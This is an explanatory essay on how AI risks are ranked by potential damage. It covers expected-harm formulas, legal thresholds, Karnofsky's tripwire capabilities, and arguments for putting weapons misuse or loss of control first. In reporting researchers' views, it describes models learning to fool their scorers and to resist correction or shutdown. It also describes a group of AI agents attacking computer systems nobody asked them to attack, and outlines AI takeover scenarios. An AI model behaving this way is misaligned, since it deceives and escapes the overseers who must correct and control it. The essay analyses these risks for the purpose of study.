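# Ranking AI Risks by Potential Damage, and Justifying Mitigation When the Damage Is Uncertain

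## What potential damage means and how it is measured

AI risk assessment means estimating what harm artificial intelligence could do, how it could happen, how severe it would be and how likely it is. Most recent work concerns general-purpose AI, which includes systems such as chatbots and coding agents that can do many kinds of tasks. The same system that helps a biologist read the literature can also help someone who wants to build a weapon, and a company that lets an AI agent manage its accounts is exposed to the agent's mistakes. Governments and AI companies cannot put equal effort into preventing every harm, so they rank the harms, openly or not. The ranking depends heavily on what they measure, and some disagreements about whether engineered pandemics matter more than mass unemployment are really about what to measure.

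### The categories and where they overlap

A widely used division comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), whose *International AI Safety Report* had an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They sort risks by how the harm comes about. Malicious use, or misuse, covers people who deliberately turn AI to harmful ends: fraud, fake sexual images, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are failures of the system itself. They run from fabricated facts and faulty code up to loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Systemic risks arise from the widespread use of AI across a society and its economy, and here Bengio and colleagues examine disruption of the labour market and the weakening of people's capacity to think and choose for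 themselves. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harms from the most capable models.)

The systemic category overlaps with a wider one, gradual social harm, which is damage that builds up without any single triggering event. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes here the concentration of power, the erosion of shared knowledge, the entrenchment of present-day values in permanent institutions, and the slow weakening of people who let machines do their thinking.

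Bengio and colleagues warn that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and the overlaps are large. Someone could instruct an AI system to escape human control, which would be misuse that leads to loss of control. A system that resisted shutdown would probably need hacking skills, so the same test result is relevant to both cyberattacks and loss of control. People might also lose control passively, by handing over so many decisions that nobody is in charge, which looks much more like a systemic risk than a malfunction. One harm can also cause another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives the example of mass unemployment that leads to political breakdown, a second-order effect that analysts often leave out.

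A ranking depends partly on which category the damage is assigned to. If an AI agent pursuing its own goal helps start an epidemic, an analyst could count the deaths under biological weapons or under loss of control. The choice raises one category relative to the other, and counting the deaths under both would count the same people twice.

### Four quantities that share the word "risk"

*Damage potential* is how much harm a category could plausibly do if things went badly, regardless of how likely that is. *Probability* is how likely the harm is. *Expected harm* combines the two by weighting each possible harm by its chance of happening. It is the closest of the three to the definition of risk in the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, which is the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. A hazard can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. Road crashes kill more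 than a million people a year, although no single crash kills many, while a large asteroid could kill billions but will almost certainly not arrive this century.

The remaining quantity is the part of the harm that AI causes. The *baseline* is the harm of a given kind that would occur without AI assistance, and *uplift* is the increase over it. AI may add a good deal to fraud, for example, but fraud existed before AI, so the total harm from fraud is of little use to a regulator estimating what restricting an AI model would achieve.

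For misuse there is a standard way to put numbers on this. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected annual harm along each route of attack as

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts per year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ is the average harm per success in some unit fixed beforehand. They do the sum with AI and without it, subtract, and add up the differences over all routes:

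$$\Delta E[H] = \sum_j \left( N_j^{\text{AI}} P_j^{\text{AI}} h_j^{\text{AI}} - N_j^{0} P_j^{0} h_j^{0} \right)$$

In an invented example, criminals attempt 1,000 ransomware attacks a year, in which they lock a victim's files and demand payment. Five percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. AI tools then raise the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 8 percent. Expected harm rises to $240 million, an uplift of $140 million. The extra attempts alone would have added $50 million, and the higher success rate alone $60 million. The other $30 million comes from the two increases combined, because expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate and the cost per success.

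A network intrusion has several stages, such as getting into the network, gaining wider permissions and moving from machine to machine. If every stage must work, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage. Five stages at 60 percent each give about 8 percent overall. Raising every stage to 80 percent brings the total to 33 percent, while making one stage certain and leaving the others at 60 percent brings it only to 13 percent. A tool that helps modestly at every stage can therefore help an attacker more than one that excels at a single stage, which is a reason to be cautious about tests that examine only one skill.

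Uplift depends on access as well as ability. Anterola and colleagues multiply their estimate by a factor for how the developer releases the model, which is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers. The factor is below 1 if only vetted customers have access, and it can be above 1 for open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and strip of safeguards.

The choice of baseline can determine the estimated damage before any evidence about AI is considered. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues use a baseline of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses recorded by the FBI's complaint centre for 2024 as a lower bound because it includes only what victims reported. If AI raised cybercrime losses by 5 percent, the added losses would be $25 billion using the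 larger baseline and $0.8 billion using the smaller one.

Researchers also have to choose what "without AI" means. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. By this definition, a developer whose new model is only slightly better than its rivals' adds very little risk, but ten such releases in a row might together add a lot. An uplift study, in which researchers give one group of people an AI model and another group only the internet, for example, avoids this problem if the comparison group has no access to AI.

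The formula works for misuse because misuse happens in separate attempts. It works poorly for loss of control, since nobody knows what would count as an attempt or how many there would be in a year, and hardly at all for gradual social harm. Anterola and colleagues do not use expected harm for the automation of AI research, which could worsen several dangers without being tied to any one route to harm. They propose watching for jumps in the rate of AI progress instead. A ranking limited to categories the formula can quantify therefore leaves out some risks that might rank high.

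### Deaths, dollars and harms without a unit

Analysts usually measure harm in deaths or money. Both kinds of total depend on choices about what to count, which aren't visible in the final figure. The $500 billion figure for cybercrime, for instance, includes what organisations spend on defending themselves but excludes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

Comparing an epidemic with a wave of bank fraud requires converting deaths into dollars, usually with the *value of a statistical life*. Economists estimate this value from how people trade money against small risks, such as the extra wages they accept for dangerous jobs. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. US agencies use values of about $10 million, though the exact figure varies. The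 value applies to small changes in risk. It is not the price of a particular person's life or the amount someone would accept in exchange for certain death.

Converting deaths to dollars gives strange results at the extremes because the method was developed for small risks. At $10 million each, the deaths of 8 billion people come to $80 quadrillion, several hundred times what the world economy produces in a year. No one could pay that much to avoid anything, so the figure is a poor measure of the damage from extinction.

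Other harms have no agreed unit. In a survey across 10 countries that Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2 percent of respondents reported that someone had made non-consensual intimate images of them. This harm is serious and its victims can be counted, but there is no accepted rate for converting that count into deaths or dollars. There is not even a count for lost trust in the news or for a population that defers to machines. Chin notes that earlier work describes harms by attributes including tangibility, quantifiability and reversibility. A harm may be both hard to quantify and hard to reverse, and leaving it out of the total amounts to valuing it at zero.

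### Fat tails and deep uncertainty

A distribution of harms has a *fat tail* when rare, extreme outcomes account for much or most of the expected harm. Epidemics have a fat tail. Grey and Segerie cite a toll of 50 to 100 million for the 1918 influenza, more than many ordinary outbreaks combined. Human height does not, because no one is tall enough to shift the average of a large crowd. Suppose that 99 in 100 events kill 10 people each and the remaining one kills 100,000. The average is about 1,010 deaths per event, nearly all of them due to the rare case. Someone with records of only 20 events would have an 82 percent chance of never having seen the rare case, and would then estimate the average at 10. When harms have a fat tail, a long record without a disaster is therefore weak evidence of safety, and how much protection is justified can depend on the mathematics of the tail.

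*Deep uncertainty* differs in that the probabilities themselves are unknown or disputed. The range for cybercrime is wide, but an analyst can still put its ends into the formula. With loss of control, experts disagree about whether the worst scenarios are possible at all. Bengio and colleagues attribute this to disagreement about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. They describe the risk as one of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. There is no series of past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and if one expert says 1 percent and another says 20, averaging their estimates may give a number that neither believes. The difficulty extends beyond speculative scenarios. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support a numerical threshold.

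### Where the law draws the line

Legislators have also defined "catastrophic", and their threshold is far lower than the ones researchers use. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of frontier models, which are models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or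 evading the control of its developer or user. The legal database Counsel Stack gives the same casualty and damage thresholds in its 2026 copy of the codified section.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages. The governor signed a replacement on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The new version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows California's law almost word for word. It sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damages, and adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE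 Act for Frontier AI Models*. A federal bill, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), uses the same two thresholds in its July 2026 text, so they are becoming a convention.

At $10 million a life, 50 deaths come to $500 million, half the $1 billion property figure. New York's earlier figure of 100 deaths came to exactly $1 billion. The drafters may not have done this calculation, but the present wording treats one death as equal to $20 million in property damage.

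The other conditions matter at least as much as the numerical thresholds. The harm must arise from a single incident, so a million separate frauds of $2,000 each, $2 billion in all, fall outside the definition, as does nearly all gradual social harm. On a plain reading, so does a cyberattack that a criminal gang directs by hand with AI help, because the cyberattack clause requires the absence of meaningful human oversight. Both statutes also exclude information that a model gives out if people could find it in much the same form elsewhere, which is in effect a baseline test. Neither statute puts a number on the probability of harm. Anterola and colleagues use the $1 billion figure as a benchmark for their annual totals, while acknowledging that the statutory rule concerns single incidents.

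Researchers reserve the word "catastrophic" for events far larger than the statutory death toll, which a fire in a single apartment block could reach. Chin's definition of a catastrophic risk gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as examples. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected, or some 800 million people. They place existential risks, from which humanity could never recover its full potential, above that level. Two people can therefore agree that a model poses a "catastrophic risk" while their estimates of the damage differ by a factor of ten million.

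### One year, two categories, three rankings

An invented example comparing online fraud with the deliberate release of an engineered pathogen shows how much the choice of quantity matters. Without AI, fraudsters make a million attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and the average loss is $50,000, so expected harm is $1 billion a year. AI raises the attempts to 1.1 million and changes nothing else. The largest single theft anyone thinks plausible is $500 million.

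Without AI, someone tries to release a pathogen once every two years, and each attempt has a 0.2 percent chance of success. A successful release kills 20,000 people on average, a loss of $200 billion at $10 million a life, so the expected harm is $200 million a year. AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success. The worst plausible release kills a million people.

| Ranked by | Online fraud | Engineered pathogen | Comes first |
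|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible event | $500 million | $10 trillion | Pathogen |
| Expected annual harm, with AI | $1.1 billion | $800 million | Fraud |
| Annual harm added by AI | $100 million | $600 million | Pathogen |

A police chief trying to reduce this year's losses would look at the middle row. Someone deciding which safeguards an AI developer should install has more reason to look at the bottom row, and a planner stocking vaccines has more reason to look at the top row. People judging from experience would favour the police chief's view, because after ten such years $11 billion would have been lost to fraud and, with 96 percent probability, no one would have died from a released pathogen.

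The ranking in the middle row is also fragile. If the pathogen's chance of success is 0.6 percent instead of 0.4, its expected harm rises to $1.2 billion, ahead of fraud. The pathogen also comes first, narrowly, if a life is valued at $14 million instead of $10 million. At one attempt a year, it would take centuries of records to distinguish a 0.4 percent chance from a 0.6 percent one.

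## The case for putting weapons misuse first

Online fraud and an engineered pathogen swapped places in the ranking when one probability moved from 0.4 to 0.6 percent, and nobody can estimate such a probability that precisely. Some people therefore give probabilities less weight and rank categories by the damage from a plausible event they can describe in detail, including who would cause it, with what resources, and how the harm would spread. This approach puts biological weapons first, usually alongside chemical weapons, because a deliberate pandemic is easy to describe and could kill millions of people.

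The AI developer Anthropic gave two reasons for making biology a priority in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). A virus, unlike most weapons, can spread far beyond its first victims. Laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA have also become cheaper and easier to get, so a lack of materials stops fewer people than it used to. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, is quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calling biology "by far the area I'm most worried about." Outside the AI companies, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* ranks weapons technology as the biggest misuse threat, although it treats cyberattacks as a near-term danger alongside bioweapons.

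Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published that December, is the fullest early statement of the reasoning. It proposes six candidate "tripwires", meaning abilities that should trigger burdensome safeguards if an AI model has them. Karnofsky discusses how much damage each could do and how good the evidence is, so a reader can work out a ranking, although he does not give one himself.

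### What a threat needs to make the list

Karnofsky used five criteria to choose the capabilities on the list. There has to be a plausible account of how the capability would endanger society, the damage without safeguards has to be very high, and keeping the risk low has to be difficult. The description also has to be precise enough for someone to design a demanding test, and the capability has to be one that might arrive fairly soon. Only one of these criteria concerns the size of the damage, so a harm's absence from the list is poor evidence that the harm is small. For example, Karnofsky left out manipulation outside politics, but noted that many people worry about it and that few had linked a test to a particular risk.

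On damage, he looked for threats with "a nontrivial likelihood" of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or "a substantial likelihood" of one costing more than $10 billion. If, for illustration, the first phrase means 1 percent and the second 10 percent, the expected loss is at least $1 billion in each case. At $10 million a life, $100 billion corresponds to 10,000 deaths and $10 billion to 1,000. These thresholds are 100 times and 10 times the $1 billion in the California and New York statutes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, is in the same range. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

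The dollar figures are a rough substitute for a stricter test. Karnofsky wrote that, in principle, safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including what people lose when a useful AI system is delayed or restricted.

The damage also has to stay high after society reacts, which rules out fraud. Karnofsky thought that if criminals started using a capable AI model for large-scale fraud, banks might respond to the early cases by spending more on detection, some of it on the same kind of AI, and so cut the losses before they became very large. Fraud consists of many small crimes, so people have time to learn from the first ones, whereas the first successful attack with a contagious pathogen could be the whole catastrophe. Similarly, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company prepares in advance for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net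 new, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

The argument about fraud is reasonable, but it is a prediction about how banks will behave and leaves out the cost of the defence. If banks had to spend an extra $20 billion a year to hold losses steady, society would still be $20 billion a year worse off. Karnofsky also applied a looser standard to cyberattacks than to fraud. He accepted that defenders might catch up in the long run, but still counted the damage attackers could do in the meantime.

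### The six capabilities

The table puts the capabilities in order of how well Karnofsky could support a damage estimate.

| Capability | Past event used for comparison | Karnofsky's view of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Covid-19 | Trillions of dollars or more |
| Raising a mid-level state weapons programme to the level of top experts | Natural pandemics | Possibly much higher than a natural pandemic |
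| Greatly speeding up the discovery or use of software vulnerabilities | NotPetya, 2017 | Tens of billions of dollars a year |
| Raising a mid-level state's hacking to the level of top intelligence services | Theft of US government personnel records | Hard to estimate |
| Making professional persuasion much cheaper | None | Difficult to quantify |
| Automating AI research | None | Extreme but speculative |

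**Biological and chemical weapons.** Few people could make a weapon that causes a catastrophe, and few would want to. Karnofsky focused on the people who are in both groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 person in 10,000 has the expertise, 1 in a million has the intent, and the two are unrelated. In a population of 8 billion, 8,000 people have the intent, but on average fewer than one of them also has the expertise. An AI model that advised people as well as a human expert could give all 8,000 access to that expertise. They would still need materials and somewhere to work, and Karnofsky accepted that strict controls on DNA synthesis and other key technologies might contain the risk.

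He used Covid-19 to gauge the damage. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs put the lost economic output in the trillions of dollars, and he cited other estimates that were higher. Lost output does not include the value of the lives lost.

This comparison works only for contagious agents. Chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, so the damage from Covid-19 is no guide to the damage they would do. They are at the top of the table mainly because Karnofsky grouped them with biological weapons.

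He listed state programmes separately because AI could give many governments the equivalent of a team of top specialists without their having to recruit one in secret. He worried that the resulting weapons, which could be worse than anything in nature, might be used in war or released by accident. There are far fewer governments than individuals, and a government has reason to fear a pathogen that might infect its own population, so state programmes could cause fewer releases, though each could do more damage.

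AI companies have kept a similar distinction. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates known weapons from novel ones, and the novel weapons of concern are those that could have consequences comparable to Covid-19 or worse. By this standard, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

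**Software vulnerabilities** are flaws that an attacker can use to break into a system or damage it. The 2017 NotPetya attack relied largely on two hacking tools, EternalBlue and Mimikatz, and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. If AI made such tools far more common and defenders could not keep up, Karnofsky thought the damage might reach tens of billions of dollars a year, which would take only two or three attacks like NotPetya annually. As evidence against this, he noted that many years have passed with no attack on this scale and that the general trend in damage appeared to be downward.

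The damage criterion concerns a single catastrophe, but the estimate is an annual total. One attack on the scale of NotPetya only just reaches the $10 billion mark. If every kind of cybercrime were counted, a 5 percent rise on the baseline that Anterola and colleagues use would match Karnofsky's entire estimate. Cyber misuse looks small beside biology partly because a ranking based on describable events leaves out the ordinary crimes that make up much of the total.

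AI has since come close to the capability he had in mind. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The damage depends on whether attackers exploit such flaws before defenders fix them.

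**State-level hacking.** A government with moderate resources could use AI to steal secrets on a large scale or disable power and water plants. Karnofsky called the damage hard to estimate. When hackers stole records from the US Office of Personnel Management, the most important effect was arguably the harm to American covert operations in China, and it is not clear how to put a price on that. Predicting what would happen if such thefts became common is even harder. He thought the case based on potential damage was probably weaker for both cyber capabilities than for some of the other risks.

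Researchers can measure how persuasive AI is, even though they cannot measure the harm its persuasion could cause. Karnofsky suggested testing whether AI lowers the cost of changing someone's vote. An experiment might show that the cost had fallen from $100 to $10, but there is no agreed way to put a dollar value on a manipulated election or the loss of public faith in elections. He thought the harm was at least plausibly large enough to justify including persuasion. But a few months later, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025).

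**Automated AI research.** If AI could do the work of a leading company's researchers, that might be like hiring hundreds of thousands more of them. Progress could then be so fast that new weapons, AI systems with dangerous goals and sudden shifts in military power all arrive before anyone has prepared. Karnofsky noted that such stakes have led some people to discuss extinction, and he called the risks "speculative and highly debatable". The table ranks this capability last because no past event resembles it, though it would rank first by worst outcome. Loss of control is not one of the six entries and appears mostly as a possible result of automated research. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research.

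### How much "at least plausible" establishes

Karnofsky wrote that it was "at least plausible" that the two cyber risks could justify heavy investment in safeguards, but that further analysis might show otherwise. He was claiming only that nothing known at the time ruled out a benefit larger than the cost. Showing that the benefit is larger would require estimating the probability that AI causes the damage, the share of the damage that safeguards would prevent, and the full cost of the safeguards. He acknowledged that he had not analysed any of the risks in depth.

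Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI will add $30 billion a year to the damage from cyberattacks, for an expected increase of $15 billion a year. A safeguard that costs $5 billion a year is worth having if it prevents more than a third of that increase. If it prevents only a fifth, perhaps because attackers switch to another company's model, it costs society $2 billion a year more than it saves. Karnofsky's statement is compatible with either result. The case for biological safeguards is easier to make. A $5 billion safeguard pays for itself if it lowers the annual probability of a $3 trillion pandemic by 1 in 600, though it is very hard to find out whether a safeguard does even that.

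Karnofsky defended acting on so little analysis by arguing that AI companies do not wait for a full cost-benefit study before they build more powerful systems, so they should not wait for one before they plan and commit to safeguards. This is a good argument for planning, which is cheap, but a weaker one for expensive safeguards, because failing to examine one decision does not justify failing to examine another. Karnofsky himself had written three months earlier, in a companion paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that whether any such commitment is wise depends on the specifics of the risk.

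Companies have since begun to devote substantial resources to the category where he thought the case was weaker. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided to revise its framework after Astra came close to the Critical cyber threshold, and that its new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 percent. This is some evidence of how much OpenAI values protection, but weak evidence of the damage to society, since the company is also protecting its reputation and its own systems.

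Karnofsky disclosed in the Carnegie paper that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He has since joined Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky advocated the company's move away from specific commitments. One reader commenting on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) was astonished that other commenters had not raised the conflict of interest.

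The interest could bias a ranking in more than one way. Warnings about powerful AI may impress investors or encourage rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. A list of dangers that developers can manage with filters and better security also lets them continue most of their ordinary business, whereas mass unemployment, which is not on the list, could result from selling the product successfully. The interest does not affect the Covid-19 comparison, which anyone can check, but it is a better reason for caution about his judgements of what is plausible, which readers have to take largely on trust.

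### Covid-19 and NotPetya as anchors

The best argument for basing damage estimates on past events is that people can check them. Someone who doubts that NotPetya cost $10 billion can examine the victims' losses, and someone who expects a biological attack to do less damage than Covid-19 can explain which part of the comparison is wrong. Nobody can check an estimate of the damage from automated AI research in a similar way.

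But the cost of Covid-19 supplies only one of the three numbers needed to calculate expected harm, the harm per successful attack. The other two are how many people would try and how often they would succeed. Covid-19 was not a weapon, and no known biological attack has caused anything close to the same damage. If AI raises the annual chance of a $3 trillion pandemic by 0.1 percentage points, the expected damage is $3 billion a year, a fifth of the $15 billion in the cyber example. Biology ranks above cyber if deaths are also counted. A pandemic that killed 5 million people would cost a further $50 trillion at $10 million a life, raising the expected damage to $53 billion a year. The case for putting biology first can therefore hold even at quite low probabilities, provided that it counts lives as well as lost output.

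Better records of attempts would help, but attempts are hard to recognise. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked requests for help with research that could have led to biological weapons. One request concerned a grant application, and Anthropic acknowledged that such research could also lead to better vaccines and treatments. It isn't obvious whether an analyst should count that request as an attempt.

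Historical anchors also favour harms with long records. People have recorded epidemics for centuries but large cyberattacks for only a few decades. When a harm has a fat tail, a short record is more likely to lack the worst cases, so NotPetya may be a poorer guide to the worst possible cyberattack than Covid-19 is to the worst possible pandemic. Karnofsky mentioned that the United States had reportedly planned for a coordinated attack on critical infrastructure in at least one case. Historical figures leave out attacks that were planned but never carried out, however much damage they would have done.

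A ranking that requires an anchor will put harms without any precedent at the bottom, whatever their size. People who worry most about biology do not have to accept such a ranking. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) lists biological weapons first among four priorities, but it also includes loss of control and automated research, on the grounds that the potential harm is severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Even for biology, a good anchor does not settle how large the risk is. In its 2025 explanation of why it prioritises biological risk, Anthropic acknowledged an internal debate about the size of the risk and whether anyone can meaningfully estimate it.

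## The case for putting loss of control first

People who worry most about loss of control think a ranking should not require a precedent, since human extinction could never have one. They argue that AI systems more capable than humans might take control of the world, that everyone might die as a result, and that no one could then repair the mistake. They also expect AI to do more and more AI research, which could bring the danger on quickly and make every other category of risk worse.

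The best-known expression of this concern is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI. They did not give a probability or a mechanism, so someone who feared only AI-designed pathogens could have signed. The CAIS statement is good evidence that prominent researchers take extinction seriously, but not that they rank loss of control above all other AI risks.

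Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI models on human ratings and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, has been more specific. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after. He said a takeover would end human self-determination even if everyone lived.

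Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" over three years if development continues as fast as possible. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later he said on a podcast that the risk over the next year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. A steady 10 percent a year comes to only 27 percent over three years, but the two figures are compatible because he expects much of the risk to come later and the coin flip assumes that nobody slows down.

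His worry starts with how companies train their models. A developer wants a model that helps people but can only reward answers that get high scores, so the model may learn to get high scores by any means, including fooling whoever does the scoring. This becomes harder to catch as models become more capable than the people checking them. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton, at the same lectures, compared the problem to a five-year-old supervising an adult. A system that has learned the wrong goal also has a reason to resist correction, because it is less likely to achieve that goal if people switch it off.

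In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a post from September, Dario Amodei (2026) worries about a nearer and smaller disaster. He discusses an incident in which a large group of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks a more capable group with similar tendencies could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. At $10 million a life, $500 billion is equivalent to 50,000 deaths, far fewer than a bad pandemic would cause. The scenario would put loss of control first only if the damage kept growing, as Amodei expects it to if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails. He does not rank the categories in the post, and he has called biology the area that worried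 him most.

Both men have a stake in the industry. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company is winning the race he warns about and is preparing to sell shares to the public. But some people with less to gain agree with Amodei. After resigning, Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that humanity might not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any human.

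### The argument from magnitude

Someone can put loss of control first while believing that it probably won't happen. A 1 percent chance that it kills all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths. An engineered pandemic that killed 100 million people would need an 80 percent chance to match that. If the pandemic's chance were 2 percent, it would account for 2 million expected deaths, and loss of control would rank higher as long as its chance of killing everyone was above 1 in 4,000.

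The urgency of a 1 percent risk depends heavily on the period it covers. Eighty million expected deaths come to 800,000 a year over a century, which is fewer than die on the roads, but 8 million a year over a decade. Christiano's short timescale therefore adds as much urgency to his warning as his probabilities do.

Multiplying the probability of a takeover by 8 billion also overstates expected deaths, since a takeover might leave many people alive. If the chance of a takeover is 10 percent and one takeover in five kills everyone, the chance of extinction is 2 percent, or 160 million expected deaths. This total leaves out the other four-fifths of takeovers, although permanent loss of self-government would be an enormous harm.

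An engineered pathogen might conceivably kill everyone too, so the scale of the potential damage alone does not put AI ahead of biology. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century was about 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. One reason to rank AI higher is that an AI system with a goal could change its plans when people resisted, whereas a virus cannot plan around a quarantine or look for survivors on remote islands.

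Ord and the philosopher Nick Bostrom consider the potential loss much larger because they also count people not yet born. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposed that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each lives for about a century, that makes $10^{16}$ future lives. A 1 percent chance of losing them is an expected loss of $10^{14}$ lives, more than a million times the 80 million. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. Ord similarly argues that extinction would kill everyone alive at the time and also destroy humanity's whole potential.

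Many people do not accept this step. Some deny that failing to bring people into existence harms anyone, and others doubt that tiny chances of vast losses should govern decisions. The step puts any threat of extinction far above any disaster that people could recover from, but it does not change the order of AI and an extinction-level pathogen, because it multiplies the damage from both by the same factor.

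The comparison with a pandemic that kills 100 million people counted only the present population, and loss of control still ranked higher. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from a group known for its work on the long-term future, likewise notes that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might justify a focus on the largest AI risks. Considering future generations adds a reason to treat irreversibility as a harm in itself. Grey and Segerie note that societies usually improve their safeguards after a disaster but cannot do so after an existential one, so all the protection has to be in place beforehand.

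### How automated research could worsen the other categories

If AI systems can do most of the work of building their successors, each generation may arrive sooner than the last. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Amodei believes it has begun across the industry and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. Christiano saw perhaps a one-in-three chance that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would arrive within a year unless the industry slows down.

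Faster AI research would give defenders less time to prepare in every category. Suppose an AI model able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen is four years away at the present pace, and governments need three years to set up screening of DNA orders. They would finish with a year to spare. If research goes four times as fast, the model arrives after one year, and there is no screening for the next two years. The same arithmetic applies to repairing software and retraining workers. Someone who ranks biology first might therefore still prioritize controlling automated research.

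Peter Slattery, a researcher at MIT, takes the danger of a runaway feedback loop seriously but said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about whether it is feasible, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). Better algorithms still need computer chips and long experiments, which could slow progress even if AI wrote all the code.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)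 reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

### A probability built from premises

The argument from magnitude needs a probability of takeover, but there are no past takeovers to count and no baseline, so analysts have to estimate it by reasoning. Of all the risk categories they try to quantify, this one has the least evidence behind its estimate. Many experts simply name a figure. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Hinton gives a figure of 10 to 20 percent, but also said that anyone who gives such numbers is making "a wild guess".

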